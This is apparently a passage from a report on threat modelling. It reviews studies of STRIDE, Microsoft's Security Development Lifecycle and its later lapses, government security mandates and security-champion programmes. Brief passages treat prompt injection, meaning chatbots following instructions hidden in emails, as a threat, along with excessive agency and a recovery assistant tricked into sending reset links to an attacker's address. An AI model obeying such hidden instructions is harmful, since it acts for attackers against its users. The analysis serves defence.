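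The figure of 541 counts only the attempts that the new sensors detected, and it can't be compared with an earlier count because nobody had been monitoring those computers. The agency's lead engineer for the sensors thought that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but "could have" covers unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones.

It is also unclear how much the method itself contributed. Each participant spent a session with an expert who kept them thinking about what could go wrong in their job, and a different set of questions might have worked as well. That would fit the password experiments, where a single sentence about security made a large difference. Thirteen of the 25 participants said the method hadn't shown them anything new, and seven of those called it a rearrangement of ideas they already knew.

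The participants were volunteers in one organisation who defended systems that were already running. None of them had to delay a product to follow their own plan. A product team that finds a gap a week before launch has to choose between fixing it and launching on time, and the study can't show which the team would choose. The closest the study comes to commercial pressure is the four people who were too busy.

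One participant had trouble applying the method to cloud services, saying "there's this other castle somewhere out there, we don't know where". A company that rents its AI model has the same problem.

The reward scheme is the result most relevant to adversarial testing. One participant's threat model led the agency to invite strangers to attack its website, and in a day they found three flaws that the agency didn't know about. It then approved a permanent programme.

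### What students found with STRIDE

The New York study shows what people did with their threat models but can't show how many threats they missed. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured missed threats in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, in which 57 master's students used STRIDE on an online publishing system for newspapers. Teams of three to five drew a diagram of how data moved between people, programs and databases. They used a chart to identify which of STRIDE's six kinds of threat could apply to each element, then worked through checklists of specific attacks.

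In the first two years of the study, ten teams spent an average of 25 person-hours each. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. They found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls, using much larger diagrams. They took 74 person-hours each and did slightly worse. Over the whole study, 19% to 24% of the reported threats were wrong, and teams missed 64% to 69% of the threats they should have found.

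The researchers counted missed threats against a catalogue of possible attacks without weighing how dangerous each one was, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how many serious threats teams missed. A team could miss most of the catalogue and still find the worst threat, or find most of it and miss the worst. Results also varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that worked longer didn't reliably find more.

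The students found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. A company could make the same mistake and treat a finished threat model as proof that it had thought of everything.

The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before they used STRIDE. Although the researchers had explicitly asked them to cover authentication, meaning how the system checks who someone is, all four teams assumed that such a check existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they wrote requirements about hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and suspicious login attempts. This is weak evidence that STRIDE helped, because there were only four teams and no control group, and a second look tends to help anyway. But the teams' initial omission closely resembles the missing email check in Meta's recovery tool.

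Analysts using STRIDE can go through the diagram element by element or look at each interaction, such as a command that one device sends to another. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared these variants with 45 students, mostly in pairs, who analysed a home monitoring system. It repeated an experiment by Tuma and Scandariato with 110 students in larger teams.

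| Experiment and variant | Hours per team | Correct threats per team | Correct threats an hour | Share of reported threats that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by element | 3.5 | 14.3 | 4.35 | 62% |
| Original, by interaction | 3.95 | 11.6 | 3.27 | 58% |
| Replication, by element | 2.27 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Replication, by interaction | 1.91 | 5.9 | 3.57 | 43% |

Neither the original experiment nor the replication found a significant difference between the variants in speed or correctness, and the variant that did better in the original did worse in the replication. Mbaka and Tuma couldn't show that the variants were equivalent either. Their correctness figures are low partly because marking was strict, and a threat without a description or an assumption counted as wrong. One team had 63 threats marked wrong, apparently mostly for that reason.

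These hours are for whole teams. Dividing by team size gives roughly 1.3 to 1.8 correct threats per person-hour in the replication and about 1 in the original, which is close to what Scandariato and colleagues found.

### What one AI feature would cost to analyse

The diagrams from the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study had 14 elements on average. A diagram of the shop's order chatbot would have about as many: the customer, the chatbot, the rented model, the order system and the customer database, plus eight flows of data between them. A STRIDE analysis of it should therefore take about 25 person-hours, less than a day's work for four people, and would cost $2,500 at an assumed $100 an hour. A team new to the method would also need training. The students in the study had 7.5 hours of lectures, which would add a one-time cost of $3,000 for four people.

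The company would get an incomplete list for its money. If every team missed 64% of the threats independently of the others, two teams would together miss 0.64², or 41%, and four teams would miss 17%. Finding at least 80% of the threats would take four teams and cost $10,000. Real teams are likely to miss some of the same threats, so the true cost would be higher. One team's attempt at a feature as complicated as the third-year system would cost about $7,400.

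A session like the ones in New York would cost even less, at $800 for four people spending two hours each. Nobody measured how many threats these sessions miss.

These are rough figures based on students, and professionals could be faster or just more thorough. They also leave out the cost of fixing any problems found. Even so, the main expense is delay, not wages. In the worked example about releasing first, each week of delay cost $1 million, so holding up a launch for one day would cost more than 50 times as much as the analysis. A team that does the analysis while it is still designing the feature avoids nearly all of the cost of delay and has more time for repairs.

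### Why teams do it once and stop

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations in fields such as energy, finance and transport. The interviews help explain why a team models a system once and then neither repeats the exercise nor acts on the results. They can't explain why a company would give up threat modelling entirely, because none of the organisations had done so.

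Everyone agreed that teams should revisit a threat model when the software changes, but few did. The security staff who ran the sessions didn't have time to help every team. They were also working through a backlog of high-risk applications that were already live, which left less time for new ones. Some problems in the live applications had become almost impossible to fix. Some teams asked for a session only when their deadline was close.

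The sessions were slow to start because up-to-date diagrams of the software rarely existed. Developers also usually needed a security specialist in the room because, although they could learn the procedure quickly enough, they didn't know what an expert would look for.

After a session, the team mostly decided whether to act on the results. That depended on the product owner, who sets the team's priorities, and one interviewee's product owner didn't find the results "exciting enough right now". Interviewees blamed the teams' other work more than a lack of interest in security. When the business wanted to release quickly, deciding what to do about a threat could turn into a long argument. Commercial pressure here acts after somebody has found the danger, so making threat modelling easier would do little to relieve it.

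Managers were hard to persuade because nobody could show them what threat modelling achieved. One specialist admitted that "it's an article of faith and we are part of the threat modeling church". The interviewees did cite some successes, including a ransomware attack that one organisation avoided because it had analysed a product before buying it. Most of them advocated threat modelling, so their complaints about it are more convincing than their praise. Few wanted to make it compulsory, because they feared that teams would do it only to meet the requirement.

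### Threat modelling methods for AI features

Analysts can apply STRIDE to an AI feature if they add what is known about attacks on AI. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses STRIDE and two catalogues of such attacks to analyse a healthcare assistant. The threats fell into three groups: ordinary attacks such as stealing passwords, technical attacks on the model, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection.

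Several researchers have designed threat-modelling methods specifically for AI, but few have tried them on a real product. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies three of them to a smaller company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of a language model. It then checks the results against OWASP's list of the ten main risks for such applications, nine of which were relevant.

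Two of the methods found threats in four of the nine categories. The third, based on STRIDE, found threats in three and missed prompt injection. None of them identified excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than is safe. That is a serious gap, since critics complained of excessive agency in Meta's assistant. The researchers matched threats to categories cautiously, so they may have undercounted a little.

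Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results. They said its most valuable findings were the threats of prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks of sensitive information, and one doubted that the team would have noticed the risk of leaks on its own. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with its own software. But they judged the methods from the report without using them, and nobody recorded how long the analysis took.

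The study helps check the cost estimate. The whole system had 46 elements, about as many as the students' larger system. The AI-assisted parts that the researchers analysed, plus the data going in and out, came to about 14 elements.

### Letting a language model draft or check the threats

A language model could do much of this work itself. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) proposed a tool that would use a company's design documents, diagrams and old threat models to write a new threat model for an application built on a language model. The tool was still mostly a plan, and the only trial used ChatGPT-3.5 on a simple application. The instructions were vague, and the chatbot replied with a question about which approach to take.

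A year later, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave ThreMoLIA a proper test in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They ran it with GPT-5 on diagrams of two applications deliberately built with security flaws for people to practise on, and ran Microsoft's free threat modelling tool, which is based on STRIDE, on the same diagrams. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

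ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. In one of the applications, a bank with an AI customer support feature, ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in that feature and Microsoft's tool covered none.

The comparison is somewhat biased in ThreMoLIA's favour. Its developers ran the test, and for the bank they combined the results of two set-ups. With only the best single set-up, the total would have been 61, which is still far ahead. GPT-5 might also have seen the two applications during training, although the researchers disguised the applications' names. The biggest problem is that they didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. They argue, fairly, that a threat can be worth considering even if the application has no matching flaw.

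Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*. They tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not well enough to rely on. Sorting threats is a different skill from finding them, though, and a team can still learn of a threat from a model that puts it in the wrong category.

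If a model drafts the list of threats, somebody has to check it. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, gave 41 students ten real threats and ten bogus ones and asked them to pick out the real ones. Each student had a diagram of the system, ChatGPT-3.5, both or neither. The last column adds the real threats they accepted to the bogus ones they rejected.

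| Help available | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Right decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

ChatGPT made students more likely to accept both valid and invalid threats, so it hardly improved their judgement overall. Students with both kinds of help did little better than chance. This was a small pilot for a planned study of professionals, and today's models are far better than ChatGPT-3.5. But every student who used the chatbot accepted its first answer, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change that.

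None of these studies measured how much time a model saves. Scandariato and colleagues' figures suggest that it could be less than expected. They calculated that an exhaustive list for their smaller diagrams would contain 214 threats on average. If a model produced that list in a minute and a person spent five minutes checking each entry, the checking would take 18 person-hours, compared with 25 for the whole analysis by hand. The company would get a much fuller list but wouldn't save much work. One of the Dutch specialists had a similar worry, that tools that automatically open a ticket for every threat could create ten thousand tickets.

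There is little evidence from industry to settle the matter. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) reviewed 21 recent studies of language models in secure software development, and only three concerned threat modelling or other security planning.

Automation weakens the excuse that a company had nobody who knew about these attacks. A small firm with one engineer and a free afternoon can now get a draft that mentions prompt injection, which is probably much better than no threat model. The excuse of cost was already weak, at $2,500 for a feature like the shop's chatbot. The Dutch specialists mainly lacked time to follow up on the threats they had found, and a longer list would add to that work. Several of them also thought the discussion was more valuable than the document, because it taught developers to think about attackers. Developers who only read a model's list might not learn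 that, and nobody has yet tested whether they do.

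## Mandatory threat modelling at Microsoft and in regulation

Microsoft made threat modelling compulsory for most of its software in the mid-2000s and published vulnerability counts from before and after. Its experience helps test whether a mandate turns the work into a formality, as the Dutch specialists feared. Governments have since begun to require risk assessments and adversarial testing by law. Some of these laws cover AI, but the measured results all concern ordinary software.

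### The halt in 2002

In January 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates emailed the whole company about security. Whenever staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security".

Microsoft then paused development of its next server version of Windows so that its programmers could search the code for flaws. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) puts the pause at 10 to 12 weeks and says it also delayed updates to two existing versions of Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) puts it at two months. It also notes that the new version, Windows Server 2003, was already two years into development, so programmers were checking code they had written before security became a priority.

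During this "security push", teams modelled threats, reviewed code and attacked their own software. Microsoft said that analysing threat models uncovered half of the bugs it found in the Windows push. That is encouraging for threat modelling, although the code reviews might have caught some of the same bugs later.

The halt also dealt with commercial pressure unusually directly. A programmer who spent a week on a threat model wasn't falling behind colleagues adding features, because nobody was supposed to be adding features. Lipner and Howard, who both worked on security at Microsoft, write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that the pushes significantly affected schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

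### The steps Microsoft required

A company can't stop work for two months every year, so Microsoft spread the same activities throughout development. It called this the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and launched it in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The table is based on Lipner and Howard's description.

| Stage | What the product team had to do |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Get an adviser from the central security team and set security goals |
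| Design | Document what an attacker could reach, and model the threats to each component |
| Implementation | Follow coding standards, scan the code with automated tools, feed the program malformed input and review the code by hand |
| Verification | Carry out another security push, which also covers old code |
| Release | Undergo a Final Security Review |
| After release | Investigate reported flaws and what caused them |

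The threat model guided the later stages. Programmers took particular care over code that blocked the worst threats, and testers checked that it did. Lipner and Howard say a company would gain nothing from modelling threats if it then did nothing about them, which was roughly the Dutch specialists' complaint.

The central security team, which was independent of the product team, ran the Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished. The review began with a questionnaire and an interview. Reviewers then rechecked any bugs that had first been reported as security problems and later reclassified as harmless, a sensible precaution since a team in a hurry has a motive to reclassify them. For major releases, the reviewers also attacked the product.

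If reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the team was supposed to return to the earlier stage and deal with the cause, which could delay the release. But Lipner and Howard say the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", and they don't describe a veto that reviewers could use against an executive who wanted to launch anyway. The review gave the product team and top management an assessment of how well the software was likely to withstand attack.

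The SDL applied to any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or would be used by organisations. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that this covered about 90% of Microsoft's products. The exceptions were products such as stand-alone games for young children. These criteria would have covered almost any AI feature.

Lipner and Howard thought that threat modelling, code review and automated tools removed far more flaws than attacking the finished product, and that such attacks mainly showed whether the earlier work had succeeded. This makes sense for ordinary code but is less convincing for AI features. A team can learn from a threat model that a chatbot may follow instructions hidden in an email, but it has to attack the chatbot to learn how often this happens.

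Scheduling would also be difficult, because the reviewers needed software that would hardly change before its release. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot every few months may never have software that stable.

### What happened to the vulnerability counts

Microsoft compared earlier versions of its products with versions that had been through a security push or much of what became the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Most of its figures are counts of security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws.

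| Product | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server | Bulletins rated critical or important, first 320 days | 40 | 9 | Microsoft, 2004 |
| Windows Server | Vulnerabilities, first two and a half years | 84 | 49 | Microsoft, 2005 |
| SQL Server 2000, a database | Bulletins, 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | Microsoft, 2004 |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | Bulletins, 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | Microsoft, 2004 |

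The improvement in Windows was 78% on the early measure and 42% on the later one. The two measures count different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the benefit faded, but quoting only the 78% figure presents the more favorable result. Microsoft also graded the flaws itself. *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that Microsoft re-rated the old bulletins because it had introduced a new severity level since Windows 2000 came out. Microsoft says it applied the same rules to both versions.

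An outsider's count is more persuasive. David Litchfield, a security researcher who had found many of the flaws in both products, compared SQL Server with its competitor Oracle. Litchfield (2006), in *Which database is more secure?*, lists every flaw that outside researchers had reported and the two companies had fixed. Adding up the lists by year gives this:

| Year | SQL Server | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
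| 2001 | 5 | 9 |
| 2002 | 42 | 8 |
| 2003 | 3 | 18 |
| 2004 | 0 | 33 |
| 2005 | 0 | 67 |
| 2006, to November | 0 | 87 |

Oracle works as a rough control group. If researchers had lost interest in databases, its count of reported flaws would have fallen too, but it rose steeply. Litchfield also knew of good researchers who were examining the newest version of SQL Server and finding no flaws.

The list shows that bulletins are a crude measure, since a single one from 2002 covered 15 separate flaws. Here they understate the improvement. Litchfield counted 45 flaws in the 15 months before Service Pack 3 came out in January 2003 and 3 in the 15 months after, a drop of 93%. The number of Microsoft bulletins fell by 77%.

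However, 2002 was an exceptionally bad year for SQL Server, with eight times as many flaws as the year before, so some improvement was likely whatever Microsoft did. A burst of searching also makes the improvement look larger, because it raises the first count and leaves fewer flaws to find later. And the counts depended on a few people. If someone as productive as Litchfield switched from SQL Server to Oracle because Oracle was easier to break, SQL Server's count would fall and Oracle's would rise. His company alone had another 49 Oracle flaws waiting for a fix.

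Litchfield credits the SDL with the improvement, but SQL Server's flaws had almost disappeared by the end of 2003, before the SDL became a formal process in 2004. Most of the fall therefore followed the one-off push. SQL Server 2005 is better evidence for the permanent process, because Microsoft developed it under the SDL and it had no announced flaws in its first year.

Vulnerability counts depend heavily on how thoroughly people search. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Microsoft had disclosed more than 5,160 vulnerabilities since January, far more than in any earlier year. *Microsoft posts nearly 1,000 bugs for Patch Tuesday* (Greig, 2026) notes that researchers had warned for months that AI code-review tools would produce a flood of reports, so the rise is not good evidence that Microsoft's programmers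 had become more careless. A company that judged its threat modelling by these figures would abandon it for no good reason, and a lower count could likewise mean only that people had searched less thoroughly.

Even if the software did improve, threat modelling was only one of many changes. Microsoft's 2004 list also includes training, automated code analysis, better compilers and fewer features that an attacker could reach. That last change may explain much of any improvement. In its first two years, the web server in Windows Server 2003 needed one security bulletin, for a component that was off unless a customer installed it.

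Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. They argue that bug counts understate its value, because a good threat model stops programmers from creating some flaws. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of the people who ran the programme. Lipner and Howard also call it "premature" to make conclusive claims for the SDL, then write a few pages later that experience shows it is working.

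The push and the SDL together probably made Microsoft's software a lot safer, since the comparison with Oracle is otherwise hard to explain. But nobody can say how much of the improvement came from threat modelling, or how much a company would gain by requiring threat models and changing nothing else. Analysts who discussed a later version of Windows with Computerworld accepted that it had fewer flaws than its predecessor but thought that what attackers were targeting mattered more.

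### How the mandate lost its force

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It quoted Gates's email from 2002 and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

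The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to prove that someone has logged in. With it they could forge that proof and log in as other people. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It hadn't finished the system that would replace them automatically, and it had no alert to warn staff that an old key still worked. A second flaw let this key, which was only for consumer accounts, open the accounts of governments and companies.

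Microsoft seems to have paused a security measure to keep its service running, not to rush a launch, and then left it paused for two years. The pause may have looked reasonable at the time, as many exceptions to security rules do, but nobody was responsible for ending it.

The SDL was also a set of rules for developing software, written when Microsoft mostly sold programs that customers ran on their own computers. By 2023 Microsoft was running email for much of the US government. Replacing keys is part of operating a service, so a team could have completed every step in Lipner and Howard's table and still have left the 2016 key working. The Board doesn't say whether Microsoft's teams skipped their threat models, but it says Microsoft hadn't done enough to rebuild old systems to meet current threats, and a threat model that nobody updates also falls behind those threats.

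Commercial pressure alone is a poor explanation, because Microsoft's competitors were under it too. The Board interviewed the other large US cloud companies and found they had security controls that Microsoft lacked. After hackers attacked more than two dozen companies in 2009, Google redesigned its login system so that it could check each credential against a record of those it had issued. According to the Board, all the other major providers had worked to protect themselves against stolen keys.

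The Board's comparison with other providers makes its finding much stronger, because any company might look careless when examined just after a serious breach. Those providers were, however, describing their own practices. The Board also recommended that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements, and assess the risks fully before releasing any feature. Microsoft announced Recall about two months after the date on the report.

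### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had already announced a new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the Board's report, it backed the programme by linking its leaders' pay to security goals, Warren reported in *Microsoft overhaul treats security as ‘top priority’ after a series of failures*. In August 2024 it made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, according to GeekWire, and TechSpot reported that this would also affect pay. In a memo, Microsoft told staff that the answer to any trade-off was "security above all else".

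Counting security towards pay addresses a problem that a list of required steps doesn't. Under the SDL, someone who delayed a product to fix a flaw had followed the rules, but might still have suffered for missing the date. If security counts towards pay, the delay hurts that person less. How much less depends on how managers weigh security against launching on time, and on whether they can recognise good security work. They can easily check that someone finished a course, but it is much harder to reward an employee for preventing an attack.

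*Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Microsoft stopped developing its main products in 2002 but didn't do so this time, even though it was rushing to add AI to them.

In the latest figures, from July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that login methods designed to resist phishing protect 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations. Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and shut down 1.4 million unused apps. More than 99% of full-time employees have completed mandatory security training.

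These numbers are large, and some reflect real reductions in what an attacker could reach. But they are counts of controls and repairs, and Microsoft doesn't compare the number of successful attacks before and after these changes. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly there and twelve as having made significant progress. The previous report had 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If that number hasn't changed, the summary omits the status of ten objectives.

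Evidence about the link to pay is even more limited. HR Grapevine (2026) describes an internal memo that listed employees' focus on security among the strongest results of a staff survey that 71% of employees completed. But people whose reviews depend on security have a reason to say they focus on it. No public study compares the work of Microsoft's teams before and after the change in pay.

One of the July figures does measure how well a tool performs. Microsoft built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, settings and network together to find weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the weaknesses the system reported. A low rate of false alarms would ease one of the Dutch specialists' worries about automated tools, but the figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses the system missed.

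### A rule that the compiler enforces

Every step in the SDL depended on somebody doing it properly. Google has tried to prevent one common flaw in a way that doesn't.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. For example, someone might post a product review with a short program hidden in it. If the shop's page displays the review as written, every reader's browser runs the program, which may be able to take over the reader's account. Developers can prevent this by making the text harmless before they display it, but a large website displays text in thousands of places, and missing one is enough to allow an attack.

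*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes how Google made the mistake difficult to make. Google wrote replacements for the browser functions that cause the problem. Instead of ordinary text, the replacements accept only a special type of value, which a program can normally get only by sending the text through approved code that checks or cleans it. If a developer uses one of the original functions, an automatic checker rejects the code during compilation, the step that turns it into something a browser can run.

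A deadline has much less effect on a rule like this. A developer in a hurry can fill in a threat model carelessly, but can't launch code that doesn't compile, so the safe way is usually also the quickest. Compulsion matters because developers may ignore a safe tool when it is optional, as the Spring users in the password experiments did.

Wang and colleagues report that cross-site scripting flaws became less common in Google's code over two years of deployment. They had no control group, and a count of discovered flaws has the same weakness at Google as at Microsoft. But it is much easier to believe that Google's checker caused the decline, because it blocks the error the researchers were counting. Google's approach can still fail if the approved code has a mistake or if somebody grants an exception too easily. It also took a lot of work, including support for tens of thousands of engineers,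 to address one family of flaws.

### Whether prompt injection allows such a rule

Google's method works because browsers follow fixed rules about which text is code, so an engineer can write a function that makes any text harmless and check that it works. Language models have no such rules, and nobody knows how to write a function that would make an email safe for a model to read. A developer could still define a type called "safe prompt" and make every program use it, but the compiler could check only that programs used the type, not that the prompts were safe.

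A company can apply the same idea to what the model is able to do. In Meta's recovery assistant, the function that sends reset links could have accepted only values of the type "address on this account", which only the account database could create. A programmer who tried to pass it an address that a stranger had typed into the chat would have got an error, and the feature would not have worked. Similarly, the shop could make its order system require proof of which customer has logged in, and never rely on the chatbot for that information.

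Somebody would still have to foresee the danger when designing the function, but only once. Every team that used it afterwards would get the protection without having to think about attackers.

The approach works only when a program can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, so it doesn't prevent many kinds of abuse. Grok's editing tool used the same function to brighten a holiday photo and to undress the person in it, and no compiler could have told these requests apart. An assistant allowed to email a customer's contacts could also be tricked into sending one of them false information. For harms like these, a company still has to test how the model behaves.

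### Four mandates from governments

Microsoft and Google could relax their own rules whenever they liked, but a legal duty is harder to drop. Several laws now require some form of threat modelling, in addition to the risk assessments under the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act.

| Mandate | Who it covers | What it asks for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, US | Makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet | Evidence that the device is secure, which in practice includes a threat model | In effect since 29 March 2023 |
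| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU | An assessment of security risks, kept up to date | Some reporting duties since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, EU | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Adversarial testing, with records | In effect since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| White House agreement, US | Six large technology companies | Outside auditors and internal safety teams | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December 2026 |

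The US rule on medical devices comes closest to a compulsory launch review. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers to show that they have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and to list the software components in the device. It doesn't mention threat models, but the Food and Drug Administration's guidance recommends including one in the application, along with the results of security tests. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that ignores it risks a delay, because the agency decides whether the device can go on sale. Makers under commercial pressure therefore have a reason to do threat modelling, since submitting a good threat model is the quickest way to market. X didn't have to pass a similar review before it released Grok's editing tools.

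The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products. A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and take them into account from planning through maintenance. For most products, the manufacturer judges its own compliance, so the assessment could become the formality that the Dutch specialists feared. The Act applies to products and the online services they need to work, so it would cover something like Recall, which is part of Windows, but probably not a chatbot that exists only on a shop's website.

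Of the three laws, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must attack the model to find such risks, and document the tests. This duty falls on companies like OpenAI and Google, which were already testing their models. A bank that builds a chatbot on one of those models doesn't have to do this testing, even though the developer's tests don't cover the bank's product.

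The agreement with the White House has deadlines but isn't a legal mandate. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before the standards are settled. Anderson's objection to letting sellers pick their own evaluators seems to apply here, unless the standards limit whom the companies can hire.

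No published study appears to have measured whether any of these four mandates has reduced vulnerabilities or abuse. It's too early to tell for the Cyber Resilience Act and the White House agreement, because their main requirements haven't taken effect. The AI Act's duty is little more than a year old, and the companies it covers have since changed their testing for many other reasons.

Section 524B is old enough that researchers could study its effect by comparing devices that makers submitted shortly before March 2023 with similar ones submitted shortly after. They could give both groups to the same team of attackers, with the same amount of time for each, and see how many devices the team could break into. This would be a fairer test than counting reported vulnerabilities, because the law also requires makers to look for flaws after a device goes on sale and to disclose them, so a successful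 law might well raise the count.

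## Security champions and attempts to change security culture

A rule that every team must model threats works only if someone on the team does it properly. Many companies therefore appoint security champions, and others have tried consultants or workshops. Nearly all the research on these efforts concerns ordinary software, and most of it measures what people do about security, not whether their products became harder to abuse. The best experiment is recent and used teams of AI agents instead of people.

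### How a champions programme works

A champion is usually a developer, tester or architect, according to Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), a survey of software security at 130 firms. Some champions volunteer, and in a few firms security staff pick people who already show an interest. The security staff then train them and answer their questions. In their own teams, champions run security tools, sort real problems from false alarms, help colleagues, and make sure the product gets through its security checks. Unlike the advisers that Microsoft's central security team provided, champions already know the product's code.

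Champions keep their ordinary jobs, so a company has to decide how much of their week they can spend on security. The surveyed firms had 7,427 champions and 3,572 central security staff for about 268,000 developers. If every champion spent half a day a week on security, their combined time would equal that of about 740 full-time people, or a fifth of the central security staff. But if a product manager took back that half-day whenever a launch was close, the team would lose the champion's help when it most needed it.

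*Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (2021) explains why agile teams, which build software in short cycles, might need a security champion. These teams often give security work low priority or don't see how it would improve their project, so somebody has to argue for it.

Academic research has mostly looked at how companies set up these programmes. Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2023) reviewed that literature in *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams*. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* draws on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a large Norwegian software company. It found that champions differed noticeably in their motives and in what they thought the job was. The paper also says that little is known about whether champions are effective.

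### Where the 25% figure comes from

The most quoted evidence for security champions is that firms with them score 25% higher on security. The figure comes from Black Duck's Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) survey, and Black Duck sells security products and services. Freeman (2023), in *BSIMM14*, a post for the survey's publisher, described a "measurable impact", and Electronic Specifier's *BSIMM14 report* repeated the figure in the trade press.

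BSIMM assessors interview a firm's staff and record which of 126 security activities the firm carries out, such as writing a security policy or reviewing code. The firm's score is the number of activities recorded. A firm gets the same credit for a policy that prevents attacks as for one that doesn't, so a higher score doesn't mean its software has fewer vulnerabilities.

The percentage also seems to be wrong. Black Duck reports that the 80 firms with champions carried out 13 more activities on average than the 50 without. Adding up the survey's scorecard gives an average of 46.4 activities across all 130 firms. If both figures are right, firms with champions averaged about 51.4 activities and the rest about 38.4. Firms with champions therefore scored 34% higher than the rest, and the gap is 25% only when measured against the higher average.

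The larger figure isn't stronger evidence for champions, because the two groups of firms differed in other ways. Part of the gap is also circular, since three of the 126 activities consist of finding, training or supporting champions. These account for at most about 1.5 of the 13 extra activities.

The age of a firm's security programme probably matters more. Older programmes score higher and are also more likely to have champions. Black Duck assessed 49 of the firms at least twice, on average almost three years apart, and their scores rose by 13.1 activities between the first and second assessments. So a firm typically gained as much in that time as the gap between firms with and without champions. Some of that gain may have come from champions, because many of these firms started champions programmes between assessments, but the firms were expanding nearly everything else too.

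Black Duck admits in an appendix that it can't tell which is the cause and which is the effect, but the report's summary and Freeman's post omit this caveat. The correlation appeared again in the next edition, though that doesn't show what causes it. According to Information Security Buzz, 92% of the top-scoring firms had champions, compared with fewer than 35% of the lowest-scoring firms.

In the scorecard from the 2025 edition of Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 of 121 firms were creating or expanding a champions programme, but only six had begun to build and run tests based on abuse cases, an activity directly relevant to adversarial testing. At least 61 firms therefore had a champions programme and no such tests. Assessors give credit only for work that is reasonably formal and widespread, so some teams may have run abuse cases occasionally. Most of the firms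 (86%) also hired outsiders to attack their software. Still, champions won't necessarily start writing abuse cases once a company appoints them.

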